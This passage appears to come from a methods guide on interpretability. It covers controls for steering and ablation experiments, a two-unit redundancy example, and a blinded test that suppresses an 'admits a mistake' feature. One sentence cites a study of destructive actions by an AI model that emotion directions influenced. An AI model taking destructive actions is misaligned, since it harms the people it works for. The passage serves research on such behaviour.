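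Comparing against random directions of the same length, as Yen did for probes, would help separate specific effects from general damage. It also helps to try several strengths in both directions and check that unrelated abilities stay intact. Anthropic's study of destructive actions in Claude Mythos Preview followed part of this design and found that the directions for positive and negative emotions had opposite effects.

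An ablation that has no effect is also ambiguous. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny network in which two units, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Switching off either unit alone changes nothing because the other still copies the input, so a researcher who tested each unit separately would conclude that neither matters. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 does change the output, which shows that A can affect it. Researchers should therefore try both strengthening and suppressing a feature, and suppress similar features together.

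For the running example, the researcher needs the model that wrote the outputs and an SAE for it. They can have the model answer the 40 prompts again in three conditions: unchanged, with the "admits a mistake" feature suppressed, and with another feature of similar frequency and strength suppressed. People who do not know which condition each answer came from then count the answers that admit a mistake. Counting how often the feature fires would be circular, because suppressing the feature lowers that count whatever the model writes. If admissions fell from 14 to 4, Fisher's test would again give p ≈ 0.014, so with 40 prompts even this experiment could confirm only a large effect.
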